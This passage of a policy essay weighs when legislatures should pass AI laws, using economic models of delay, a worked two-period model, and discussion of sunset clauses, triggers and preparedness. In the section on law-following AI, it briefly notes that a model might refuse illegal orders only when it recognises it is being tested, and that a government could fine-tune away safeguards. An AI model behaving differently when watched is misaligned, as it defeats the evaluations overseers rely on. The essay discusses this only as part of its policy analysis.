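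The trigger also depends on an official who is willing to use it. In the sample text, the Commerce Secretary decides "in their reasonable discretion" whether a suitable test exists. An automatability trigger would therefore let the law take effect even if Congress could no longer pass one, but an administration that opposed the law could still keep it from taking effect. If developers supplied the test, the Secretary would also have to judge their work, which takes the same expertise that agencies are short of.

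### Leaving decisions to later, AI-assisted institutions

A more ambitious reason to wait is that AI may one day help legislatures make better laws. O'Keefe and Frazier imagine regulators using AI to draft many versions of a rule, collect detailed responses from affected companies, and answer their questions almost immediately. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI advisers that could forecast a policy's effects and identify laws that should be repealed.

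MacAskill and Moorhouse examine how far this argument applies to an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems speed up research so much that a century of progress might take a decade. A sceptic could say that the only thing worth working on now is making sure that superintelligent AI does what people want. If it turns out to be hostile, it will take over, and preparations for the explosion's other problems won't matter. If it does what people want, they can ask it to solve those problems.

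They accept this for some problems. If AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, another year of searching by hand will soon matter little. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later, but they give two main reasons not to postpone everything.

Some problems will arrive before AI is good enough to help solve them. For example, a small group might use AI to seize control of a country when AI can assist a coup but can't yet advise a legislature well on preventing one. Better AI developed later would not help the public, because the group would control it. This is a sharper form of the obsolescence argument, with a deliberate seizure of power instead of a slow decline.

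In other cases the problem comes late but the chance to deal with it comes early. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe three ways in which such a chance can close:

- **Precedents.** Countries are settling norms on autonomous weapons now, and these may affect how many drones their armies later build. The last significant treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
- **Time lags.** New institutions and treaties take years to negotiate, and a brilliant adviser might not speed this up much. Elected officials serve for years at a time, so voters may choose the people who will be in charge well before anyone knows what they will face.
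- **Ignorance about who will win.** The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. They can make that bargain only while neither knows who will be ahead, since the winner would have no reason to share afterwards.

The last of these is the most relevant to AI law. MacAskill and Moorhouse think almost everyone in the United States would agree today that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain such power, those people will have more reason to resist limits on it. The same could be true of developers. A company that doesn't know whether it will lead in five years may accept a rule that restrains the leader, but it would be harder to persuade once it had won.

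This assumes that no one knows yet who will win, which is already partly wrong. A handful of companies are far ahead of the rest, and the United States has more of them than any other country. A bargain between equals who don't know who will win is easier to describe than one between a leader and a follower who know their positions. The bargain also needs a way to hold the eventual winner to its word.

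Whether officials would use good AI advice is also uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that governments already have access to impartial experts and often choose advisers for loyalty or shared ideology instead. They also note that civil servants in sensitive jobs in Britain and the United States couldn't easily use the best models that anyone else could buy. They want governments to fix this access problem now by changing procurement rules and training staff. An institution that plans to rely on AI later has to do some of the preparation early, and part of that may require legislation.

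The argument for leaving decisions to AI-assisted institutions is therefore strongest for technical questions where no one powerful stands to lose. Future regulators may well develop a better measure of danger than 10²⁶ operations, but they are less likely to find it easier to take power from someone who already has it.

### Formal models of when to act

Economists who have modeled this choice reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about learning. In *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001) treat a law as an investment. They assume that the law's benefits are uncertain, that lawmakers can postpone the decision, and that they can't recover the costs of making a law that fails. According to Fagan and Khan, lawmakers in the model delay more when more of the costs are unrecoverable, the future is becoming clearer, the rule's value is rising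 over time, and its immediate benefits are small.

AI fits some of these conditions better than others. If today's models do little damage and later ones could do much more, the benefits of a law on catastrophic risk are small now but rising. But it isn't obvious that the future is becoming easier to predict. By May 2026, METR's scale could no longer distinguish between the best models, so at least one kind of knowledge had got worse.

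A 2004 version of *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* warns legislators against the common mistake of defending a bill by showing that its expected benefits exceed its costs. That test compares passing the bill now with never passing it, and leaves out passing it later, which may be better than both.

Parisi and colleagues also extend the model in two ways. In one extension, politicians have their own preferences about when benefits arrive. In the other, lawmakers learn something by putting the law into effect. The second extension matters for disclosure laws, because their purpose is to produce information. A legislature that waits to learn more before passing one may be waiting for information that only the law would produce.

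Other models address how fast society should adopt a technology rather than when it should pass a law. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that a new technology raises productivity in many sectors but may turn out to be dangerous. They also assume that society learns about the danger over time, and that sectors which have adopted the technology may be unable to switch back. They find that society should adopt the technology gradually at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because it could do more damage.

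Joshua Gans's model in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) assumes instead that people discover harms by using AI. Slow adoption then delays the discovery as well as the harm, so society may do better to adopt AI faster, especially if it can reverse adoption later.

"Waiting" therefore means opposite things in these two models, though both are about option value. Acemoglu and Lensman want society to delay using the technology, which preserves the option to avoid it, but enforcing that delay may take an early law. Gans's result favours delaying restrictions so that people can learn from use while keeping the option to regulate the technology.

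In Callander and Hongyi Li's model, developers know more than the government about possible harms and are reluctant to share what they know. If so, legislators won't learn about those harms just by waiting. The benefits Gans expects from wider use also shrink if companies see the harms first and don't disclose them.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between developers who can each follow or ignore safety rules. Ignoring the rules makes a developer *s* times as fast, but brings a probability *p* of a setback that destroys its gains. When the prize is close, two developers who ignore the rules reach it *s* times as quickly and keep it with probability 1 − *p*. Both would therefore do better by following the rules if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or equivalently if *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*.

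But a careless developer racing a careful one takes the whole prize, so carefulness spreads among developers only if the danger is even greater, with *p* above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two limits are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, all the developers gain from taking the risk, and a safety rule makes them worse off. Above 0.78, they are careful without a rule. Regulation helps only between the two limits, where all the developers would be better off being careful but competition pushes them to cut corners.

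This result is a reason to wait, since a regulator needs some idea of both the speed and the danger to know whether a rule will help. But Han and colleagues measure social welfare as the average payoff of the players in the race. If a developer's mistake also hurts millions of people outside the race, a rule could be worthwhile well below 0.33.

The government cannot lose its ability to act in any of these models. In Parisi and colleagues' account, lawmakers who delay miss the benefits they could have had in the meantime, but they can still act later. In Han and colleagues' model, the regulator has the same chance of catching a careless developer in every round. Callander's account of the race between lawmakers and the industry allows for that loss, but it has no equations. It explains why lawmakers could lose the option to regulate, but not how valuable that option would be if there were,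 say, a one-in-four chance of losing it.

### When the costs of delay multiply

A claim from complexity theory, the study of systems with many interacting parts, makes delay look worse than any of these models do. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that damage in such systems can spread from one part to the next. A power cut can bring down the internet connections that control the power grid, causing more power cuts. If AI systems run stock trading or water supplies, a fault in one widely used model could spread in a similar way. The paper therefore describes the harms of delay as "often multiplicative" and those of acting early as "often linear and additive".

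Suppose a problem doubles every month, while precautions cost the same amount each month. After ten months, the precautions have cost ten times the monthly amount, but the problem is about a thousand times its original size. Kolt and colleagues compare this with a pandemic, in which closing borders helps most before anyone knows how bad the disease is. Once the disease has spread everywhere, people know much more about it, but closing borders achieves little. They therefore want regulators to act on partial evidence, for instance by tightening a safety standard when early test results look dangerous rather than waiting for the final report.

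The pandemic comparison supports passing a rule early, but it can also count against passing the same rule late. If a late rule achieves little, a legislature that has missed its chance may have to spend its effort on limiting the damage instead.

The other half of the claim, that early action has only additive costs, is weaker. An extra round of tests probably costs a fixed amount, but O'Keefe and Frazier note that the opportunity costs of regulation can become much larger over time because growth compounds. If a rule cut a country's growth from 2.5% a year to 2%, its economy would be about 9% smaller after 20 years. Entrenchment can also spread an early mistake from one law to others, as happened with California's furniture standard. So the costs of early action can multiply too, though usually more slowly than an epidemic.

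Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the claim depends on how closely an AI system is connected to other systems, that isolated systems probably pose less severe risks, and that researchers still have to test the idea in particular settings. Nobody has a number for a faulty AI model comparable to epidemiologists' estimates of how many people each patient will infect. The argument is convincing for autonomous agents with access to many networks, such as those that broke into Hugging Face. Legislators can learn much less from it about the slow loss of citizens' leverage, which might grow steadily rather than by doubling.

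### A two-period model

A small model can show what happens to the value of waiting when the legislature itself may lose power. It has two periods, and the legislature must decide in the first whether to pass a law. It doesn't yet know whether the harm is real, but everyone finds out before the second period. The model uses seven quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the harm is real.
- *H₁* and *H₂* are what the harm costs in the first and second periods if no law is in force.
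- *C* is what the law costs in each period.
- *q* is the probability that the legislature loses its power before the second period.
- *r* is the probability that a working legislature repeals a law that has turned out to be unnecessary.
- *d* is the probability that an existing law still binds after the legislature has lost its power.

The law stops the harm completely while it binds. If the harm is real and no law exists in the second period, a legislature that keeps its power always passes the law then. Future costs count as much as present ones.

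In the first period, acting costs *C*. Waiting costs *H₁* if the harm is real, so its expected cost is *pH₁*.

If the harm proves real and the legislature still works, a law is in force in the second period at a cost of *C*, whether or not the legislature acted early. When the harm is real, an early law makes a difference only if the legislature has since lost its power. A legislature that waited can then do nothing, and society suffers *H₂*. If an early law exists and still binds, society bears *C* instead. The probability that the harm is real, the legislature has lost its power and the early law still binds is *pqd*, so the expected benefit of having acted early is *pqd*(*H₂* − *C*).

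If the harm turns out not to be real, waiting adds no further loss, but an early law wastes *C* if it is still in force. The law remains in force if a working legislature fails to repeal it, which has probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*), or if the legislature has lost its power but the law still binds, which has probability *qd*. The expected waste is therefore (1 − *p*)*C*[(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*) + *qd*].

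Putting the benefits of acting early on the left and its costs on the right, the legislature should act now if:

*pH₁* + *pqd*(*H₂* − *C*) > *C* + (1 − *p*)*C*[(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*) + *qd*]

Suppose a harm has a 20% chance of being real and would cost 20 in the first period and 200 in the second. Suppose also that the law costs 10 per period and that an existing law always survives the legislature's decline, so *d* is 1. (If it might not survive, an early law protects less.) These numbers are invented to show how the model works and are not estimates for AI. The table gives the expected total cost of each choice.

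| Chance of losing power (*q*) | Wait | Act now, never repeal (*r* = 0) | Act now, even chance of repeal (*r* = 0.5) | Act now, certain repeal (*r* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 13.6 | 20 | 16.8 | 13.6 |
| 0.3 | 17.4 | 20 | 17.2 | 14.4 |
| 0.4 | 21.2 | 20 | 17.6 | 15.2 |
| 1 | 44 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The top row shows the ordinary case for waiting. A permanent law costs 20 and the harm it prevents has an expected cost of 44, so a simple comparison of benefits and costs favours passing it. But a legislature that is certain to keep its power can wait at an expected cost of only 6. Relying on the simple comparison here is the mistake that Parisi and colleagues warned about. In the bottom row, the legislature is certain to lose its power, so waiting is the same as never acting, and the simple comparison gives the right answer.

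Between those extremes, acting early is better once *q* exceeds 14/38, or about 0.37, if nobody ever repeals an unnecessary law. In that case, the left side of the formula is 4 + 38*q* and the right side is 18. The threshold falls to about 0.29 if there is an even chance of repeal, and to 0.20 if repeal is certain.

With entrenchment, the risk of decline must be higher to justify acting early, as critics of early law would expect. In this example the threshold rises from 20% to 37%, which wouldn't change the decision of someone who thought decline very likely or very unlikely. The record of AI laws since 2024 suggests that legislatures can change an early law quite easily, but they mostly did so before learning whether the law was needed. The model assumes they can repeal a law only after the evidence has come in. A legislature that might also repeal a necessary law would gain less by passing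 it early.

The probability that the harm is real matters more. If *p* is 0.1 instead of 0.2, acting early is better only if *q* exceeds 0.89 without repeal or 0.80 with certain repeal. If *p* is 0.4, the thresholds fall to about 0.11 and 0.03. Two people who agree about the country's institutions could therefore still disagree about when to act because they disagree about how likely the harm from AI is.

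In this example, the prospect of cheaper compliance makes an early law more attractive, because a mistaken law would soon cost little to keep. If automation cut the law's cost from 10 to 2 in the second period, the threshold without repeal would fall from 0.37 to 0.19. O'Keefe and Frazier make a similar point when they argue that AI progress hedges the costs of AI regulation. A law passed now that took effect only in the second period could do even better, since developers would never pay the high early cost. With these numbers, the expected harm it allowed in the first period would be only 4.

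The model leaves out that real laws stop only part of a harm and that evidence rarely arrives all at once. It also leaves out that a legislature may keep its power and still fail to act on what it learns, as Congress did in the second half of 2026. Counting that failure as part of *q* would make waiting look worse, though a legislature too divided to pass a new law will often also be too divided to repeal an old one.

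Nobody has measured *q*, and it isn't clear how anyone would. The length of a period also matters. A 29% chance of losing power within five years is nearly 7% a year, which would be alarming in an established democracy. Spread over thirty years, it is just over 1% a year. Someone who expects the evidence about AI to arrive soon can therefore believe that institutions are declining and still think it safe to wait.

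## Writing laws that last and laws that can be revised

An early law may fail if the agencies and courts that enforce it decline along with the legislature.

The example in the two-period model assumed that an existing law always survives the legislature's loss of power, so that *d* is 1. Suppose instead that survival is uncertain. With the same invented numbers, and an even chance that a working legislature repeals an unnecessary law, acting early is better when

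*q* > 10 / (30*d* + 4)

Here *q* is the chance that the legislature loses its power. The table shows how high it has to be.

| Chance that the law survives (*d*) | Threshold for *q*, even chance of repeal | Threshold for *q*, certain repeal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

If the law has only an even chance of surviving, the threshold rises from 0.29 to 0.53. Below *d* = 0.2, no value of *q* justifies acting early, because even a legislature certain to lose its power would gain too little from a law so likely to fail with it.

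Whatever raises *q* will often also lower *d*. The case for acting early is stronger if the legislature fails first, for instance through deadlock, while courts and agencies keep working.

Drafters may also have to trade durability against ease of repeal. Making repeal certain lowers the threshold from 0.29 to 0.20 if the law is sure to survive. But if the same change cut the law's chance of surviving to 50%, the threshold would instead rise to 0.40. In this example, certain repeal is worth having only if the law has at least a 68% chance of surviving.

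### What keeps a rule in force

In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs point out that formal rules are only one way to protect a policy from repeal. A party can also pass policies that strengthen its allies or weaken its opponents. A law that makes it easier to form a union, for example, creates organisations that will campaign to keep the law.

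A constitutional rule is the strongest formal protection, but it is hard to obtain. An amendment to the US Constitution needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states. Once ratified, an amendment still needs someone to enforce it. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 forbids states to deny the vote because of race. After the federal government stopped using troops to protect Black voters in 1877, Southern states kept them from voting with poll taxes, literacy tests and violence. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. The amendment became useful again in 1965, when Congress relied on it to pass the Voting Rights Act, but most of the people it had failed to protect had died by then.

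Acemoglu and Robinson explain in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) why citizens might prefer lasting power to a promise. Nineteenth-century elites who feared revolution could promise to share their wealth, but they could break that promise once the danger had passed. Extending the vote was a more believable commitment because it gave poorer people a say in later decisions. If automation is going to reduce citizens' leverage, citizens should likewise prefer a say in setting future payments to a promise of them.

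Workers who won the vote in Britain could still strike or riot if anyone tried to take it away, while citizens of an automated state might have only the legal right. The history of the American South is discouraging, because Black citizens were kept from voting for decades despite having that right. It also shows that economic usefulness may not be enough, since landowners depended on Black workers throughout.

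Beneficiaries can defend a law if there are many of them and they know what they would lose. In 2005 President George W. Bush failed to move part of Social Security, the US public pension system, into private accounts, although his party controlled both houses of Congress. Alaska offers a closer precedent for a dividend from AI. Since 1982 it has paid almost every resident a yearly share of the earnings from its oil fund. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, but only a statute sets the dividend formula. When oil revenue fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the 2016 payment, and the state's supreme court ruled that legislators didn't have to follow the formula. Legislators now choose the amount each year. Alaskans still get a payment, but decades of receiving it did not protect its size.

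An independent agency can keep enforcing a law while legislators are deadlocked. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress tried to make the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau last by limiting the president's power to dismiss its director and funding it through the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court struck down the limit on dismissal in 2020 and upheld the funding arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 an acting director told the staff to stop work, and that July Congress nearly halved the bureau's funding limit. One reader of Bullock's 2026 article comments that the Supreme Court has since ended the independence of the Federal Trade Commission too.

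The Great American AI Act draft would have given CAISI a little of this protection. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, CAISI could have charged fees to large developers and their auditors. But the commerce secretary would have appointed its director, and an agency that depends on fees from a few companies may hesitate to upset them.

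### Duties built into AI systems

If a law's enforcers may disappear, a legislature could require developers to build some legal duties into AI systems. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to break a core set of laws, even when the person giving the orders insists. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". If a company told henchmen to destroy evidence, no employee would be involved who might refuse or call the police.

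The idea matters most inside government, where officials and soldiers can now refuse an illegal order. Winter and Bullock want governments to use only law-following AI. Researchers would develop tests of how reliably a system refuses illegal orders, and a statute would forbid officials to use systems that did badly. (Winter is also a co-author of *Law-Following AI*, so the two proposals aren't independent of each other.)

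Such a rule could work even after much oversight was lost, because no inspector would have to look at each decision. But someone outside the executive would still have to check which system was running, because a government with a copy of the model could secretly fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. A model might also recognise when it was being tested and refuse illegal orders only then.

A law-following AI agent may not know the facts that make an order illegal. If an official tells it to remove 10,000 people from the electoral roll because they have died, it may have no way to learn that they are alive. And a government that controls the legislature can change the law before giving an order. Law-following agents would therefore be a greater obstacle to a coup than to a slow, lawful reduction in what the state does for its citizens.

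### Definitions and tests that others can update

The same protections that make a good law last can also preserve a mistake. Legislators can limit this problem by giving a law a fixed purpose and letting someone else update the details that are likely to become outdated.

Winter and Bullock want an agency to define "frontier model", because it can revise a regulation faster than a legislature can pass a bill. Early versions of California's SB 1047 took this approach. Winter and Bullock think legislators added the $100 million threshold to reassure start-ups that the bill would not cover them. An adjustable definition gives small companies less certainty and unelected officials more power over a major technology. Winter and Bullock would limit the scope of that power and have elected bodies supervise it.

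The FRONTIER Act, the bill that took over the draft's safety rules, would let a new under secretary of commerce raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The summary mentions no power to lower them. The official could exempt ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, which would meet Dickinson and Frazier's objection to fixed thresholds. But without the power to lower thresholds, the official could not extend the law to a cheap model with dangerous abilities, the problem that DeepSeek's V3 suggested.

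A hostile official might also try to raise the thresholds until they covered nobody. The bill would require the thresholds to cover developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, so a court could block the change. A legislature that trusted the agency less could set a minimum coverage that no official could reduce.

The bill treats testing methods similarly. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praises it for licensing competing verifiers instead of writing one test into law. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable, and the earlier draft also listed obsolete methods as grounds for doing so. This is a sensible way to deal with tests that become obsolete within months as models improve, but an official still has to recognise when a method is obsolete.

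Review dates are weaker. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would have required CAISI's director to recommend each year, from January 2028, whether to update key definitions, and California's SB 53 has a similar duty. If nobody acts on the advice, the law stays in force, but so do any outdated definitions.

### Laws that wait for a trigger

O'Keefe and Frazier's automatability trigger is a *trigger clause*, which puts a duty into force only when a stated condition is met. The law professor Martin Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, wants legislatures to pass sets of such laws now. Mounting job losses might trigger extra unemployment benefits, a universal wage or higher taxes on the rich, while job growth would trigger better sick leave and smaller subsidies for companies. Some rules would use a sliding scale, so that taxes on the wealthy rise with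 inequality.

Leading developers have already promised to add safeguards when their models reach certain abilities. Skladany objects that these promises don't cover every developer, carry no penalties, and let companies decide what is safe enough. He also thinks developers would benefit from knowing in advance how the law would respond to their work.

He says that legislators could always change an adaptive law as events unfold. But they may lose the ability to do so, and a trigger would then be more useful because it needs no new vote. In the two-period model, suppose a law has no downside unless its trigger goes off in the second period. Passing it now has an expected benefit of 38*qd*, where *q* is the chance that the legislature loses its power and *d* is the chance that the law then works, including the chance that the trigger goes off when the harm is real. If the trigger has a chance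 *f* of going off when there is no harm, the expected waste is at most 8*f*. With *q* at 10% and *d* at 50%, the benefit is 1.9, so the law would be worth passing as long as the chance of a false alarm was below 24%. That is a much easier test than an ordinary early law faces. However, the law would do nothing about harm in the first period.

It is difficult to choose the condition that triggers a law. Since 1970 the United States has used a trigger to extend unemployment benefits. Workers in a state qualify for extra weeks when its insured unemployment rate reaches a set level and is at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. After the 2008 crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it no longer counted as a rise in some states, and Congress had to let states compare it with an earlier year. If Congress had been unable to act, the formula would have cut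 off the extra benefits during a severe slump.

A trigger also depends on trustworthy figures. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report. A trigger for job losses from AI would also need better data than the bureau now collects. The Great American AI Act draft would have added questions about AI to federal surveys and required yearly employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations that AI is likely to affect. These provisions were among the draft's less controversial, but a later legislature could hardly design a good employment trigger without similar ones.

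### What an expiry date costs

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so opponents can get rid of the law by blocking its renewal instead of having to win a vote to repeal it.

In the two-period model, a working legislature would renew the law if the harm was real and otherwise let it lapse, so *r* is 1. A legislature that had lost its power could not renew anything, so *d* is 0. The condition for acting early shrinks to

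*pH₁* > *C*

This condition does not depend on *q*, the chance of decline. If the legislature fails, an expiring law offers no protection after its expiry, so it has to prevent more harm before then than it costs over the same time. In the example, *pH₁* is 4 and *C* is 10, so the law is not worth passing early even if the legislature is certain to lose its power. If the law cost 3, it would be worth passing even with no risk of decline.

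For people who fear institutional decline, offering a sunset clause to win over critics of early law is therefore risky. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban expired in 2004, although polls found that most Americans supported it and President Bush had said he would sign a renewal. A sunset clause doesn't guarantee that Congress will drop bad rules either. In 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 expiring surveillance provisions in the Patriot Act of 2001 permanent.

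It isn't clear how much of the Great American AI Act draft would have expired after three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists the disclosure and audit duties among the expiring provisions, while Trahan's office mentions an expiry date only for the limit on state laws. If DLA Piper is right and Congress had deadlocked, the federal duties would have lapsed, but the states would have regained their authority. Preemption normally leaves a state law on the books, so California could have enforced SB 53 again unless the state had repealed it. The chance that some law still bound developers would then have been well above zero.

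The draft would have given Congress a little evidence before it had to decide. Developers would have needed their first audit within a year and another every six months, so each might have completed four before the third year ended. The draft's whistleblower protections would have remained after the main duties lapsed, but they covered only reports of violations of federal law, and employees would have had fewer violations to report.

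A three-year limit on state laws may also be too long. If AI's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 500-fold in that time. The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He fears that states would be unable to respond to new dangers.

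Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would let stricter state laws stand, which would keep the states as a permanent fallback. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that someone would still have to decide which state laws are "more protective". If Congress and a state legislature each had an independent 30% chance of losing their power, the chance of both losing it would be 9%. In practice the risks are connected, because the same companies lobby both, but a second legislature still offers some protection.

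Expiry dates suit the government's own powers better than developers' duties. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, so a president who wants to keep one must return to Congress. The FRONTIER Act would set similar time limits on orders that halt a dangerous model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the commerce secretary could renew a final order only by making a new written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also limit the executive branch by barring federal officials from using any other power to restrict a model on those grounds. Developers could challenge an order in court.

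### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality*, published in April 2026, recommends that governments avoid strict rules for now but prepare to write good ones quickly. It rests on four assumptions:

1. AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution may arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how best to handle them.
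3. Some government oversight of such a technology is inevitable, because it will have important military uses.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

The assumption about military uses is aimed at libertarians. Winter and Bullock point out that even people who think the government overregulated nuclear power don't want private citizens to buy nuclear weapons.

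The plan is "radical" because they would spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on it. They think the cost to taxpayers is trivial beside the stakes and worry only about measures that would slow innovation. But political capital is limited, and a legislature that uses a rare moment of agreement to fund an agency may not get another for the rules the agency is supposed to write.

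Besides reporting duties, they want Congress to pass a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley that would protect employees who tell an agency about "substantial and specific" dangers, even when no law has been broken. They want governments to test models themselves and subsidise independent testers. In the United States, the first step would be to establish CAISI in law and increase its funding. They also want governments to hire more experts than their current duties require and keep a reserve of private-sector specialists to call on in an emergency.

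The plan includes security because a government loses control of a model that a foreign state has stolen. Winter and Bullock propose that the federal government write voluntary security standards for AI companies and make compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts. They also propose that Congress choose a federal approach before overriding state laws. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so a mistaken ban on state rules would be hard to undo.

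They answer four objections, including the worry that stronger agencies would regulate too much. They reply that elected bodies can supervise the agencies and that most of the proposed measures don't let an agency restrict anyone. They add that an unprepared government is more likely to overreact in a crisis. This last point is the most persuasive because Washington responded so hurriedly to Mythos.

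They concede that flexible rules can weaken democratic legitimacy, since agencies may change them without a vote in Congress or much public comment. But if the government is unprepared, it may seize control of AI development in an emergency, and the public would then have even less influence.

They are more worried that a government will abuse its powers, so they don't propose wider emergency powers. They cite a dispute in which, in their view, the Department of War punished Anthropic for its position in contract talks by using powers meant for foreign adversaries. The same powers might be needed in a real emergency. They would rely on law-following AI as one check, and they argue that government abilities such as testing models make citizens safer without making the government much more dangerous.

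The last objection is that private bodies could do most of the regulating. Dean Ball has proposed that government certify private regulators, as have Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Winter and Bullock support private regulation but note that both proposals need a competent public office to decide which regulators to trust. A group of companies also has no legal power over a company that refuses to join.

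### Whether better-prepared governments would still serve citizens

*Radical Optionality* is a good answer to the fear that agencies will be unable to oversee AI. It helps less if the industry becomes too powerful, because most of its measures provide information and staff, and a legislature would still have to pass the substantive rules later. Callander's proposal addresses that problem more directly by giving an agency authority now.

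It also does little about citizens' loss of leverage. Its four assumptions concern what governments will know and be able to do, not whether they will still have a reason to look after people. Winter and Bullock rely on elected officials to prevent abuse, but those officials may become less responsive. A state with skilled evaluators and secure AI systems might even find it easier to replace its police and soldiers.

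Some of the measures would help citizens a little. Published safety reports give voters information that confidential reports to an agency do not, and law-following AI systems could refuse illegal orders, as a human official might have. But neither measure makes a government worse off if it neglects its citizens.

A legislature could do more by limiting how the government itself uses AI. It could require, for example, that people rather than machines decide whether to use force against citizens, and that the police and army keep enough human members to be able to refuse an order. Such rules would cost little today because people still do these jobs. As machines became cheaper, the rules would cost more and the pressure to repeal them would grow, so they would need strong protection from the start. They would also be easier to pass before anyone's career or company depended on automating these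 jobs.

Citizens still have the influence to demand such rules. According to Lau and colleagues, the November elections gave Democrats both houses of Congress and full control of government in six more states. By Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning, voters should use that influence to gain lasting rights, because promises to them will be easier to break if they become less powerful.

Passing a law early makes most sense if the law is worth passing even if it soon stops working, or if it would be hard to pass later but could survive once in place. It makes least sense if the law's mistakes would be hard to undo and its design depends on facts that will soon be clearer. The timings in the table are judgements based on these tests. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely would move licensing and bans much earlier.

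| Kind of law | If it proves unnecessary | If institutions weaken | When and how to pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Wastes some staff time | Published reports still inform the public, but agencies may ignore private ones | Early, with definitions that an agency can update |
| Whistleblower protection | Leads to a few weak lawsuits | Works as long as courts do | Early, with no expiry date |
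| Funding, hiring and testing | Wastes public money | A later government can cut the budget | Early, because expertise takes years to build |
| Outside audits | Costs developers fees and time | Fails if nobody checks the auditors | Soon after disclosure duties |
| Agency authority to write AI rules | May lead to needless rules | A president can leave it unused | Early, with a narrow scope and a minimum coverage set by law |
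| Power to halt a dangerous model | Allows a mistaken or abusive order | Becomes more open to abuse | Early, with short expiry dates and court review |
| Limits on government's use of AI | Makes public services slower or costlier | Needs courts, human staff or law-following systems to uphold it | Early, while people still do the work |
| Citizens' share of AI income | Spends money that few people needed | Recipients defend it, but a legislature may reduce it | Create the right early and let a trigger raise the payments |
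| Tax on AI use | Raises prices for users | Funds the state without giving citizens leverage | When revenue from wages falls, or earlier if companies are gaining the power to block it |
| Licensing or bans | May destroy products or companies for good | May go unenforced or protect established companies | Later, or with a trigger |
| Preemption of state laws | Stops states from trying other rules | Removes a fallback | Only with a federal standard, leaving stricter state laws in place |
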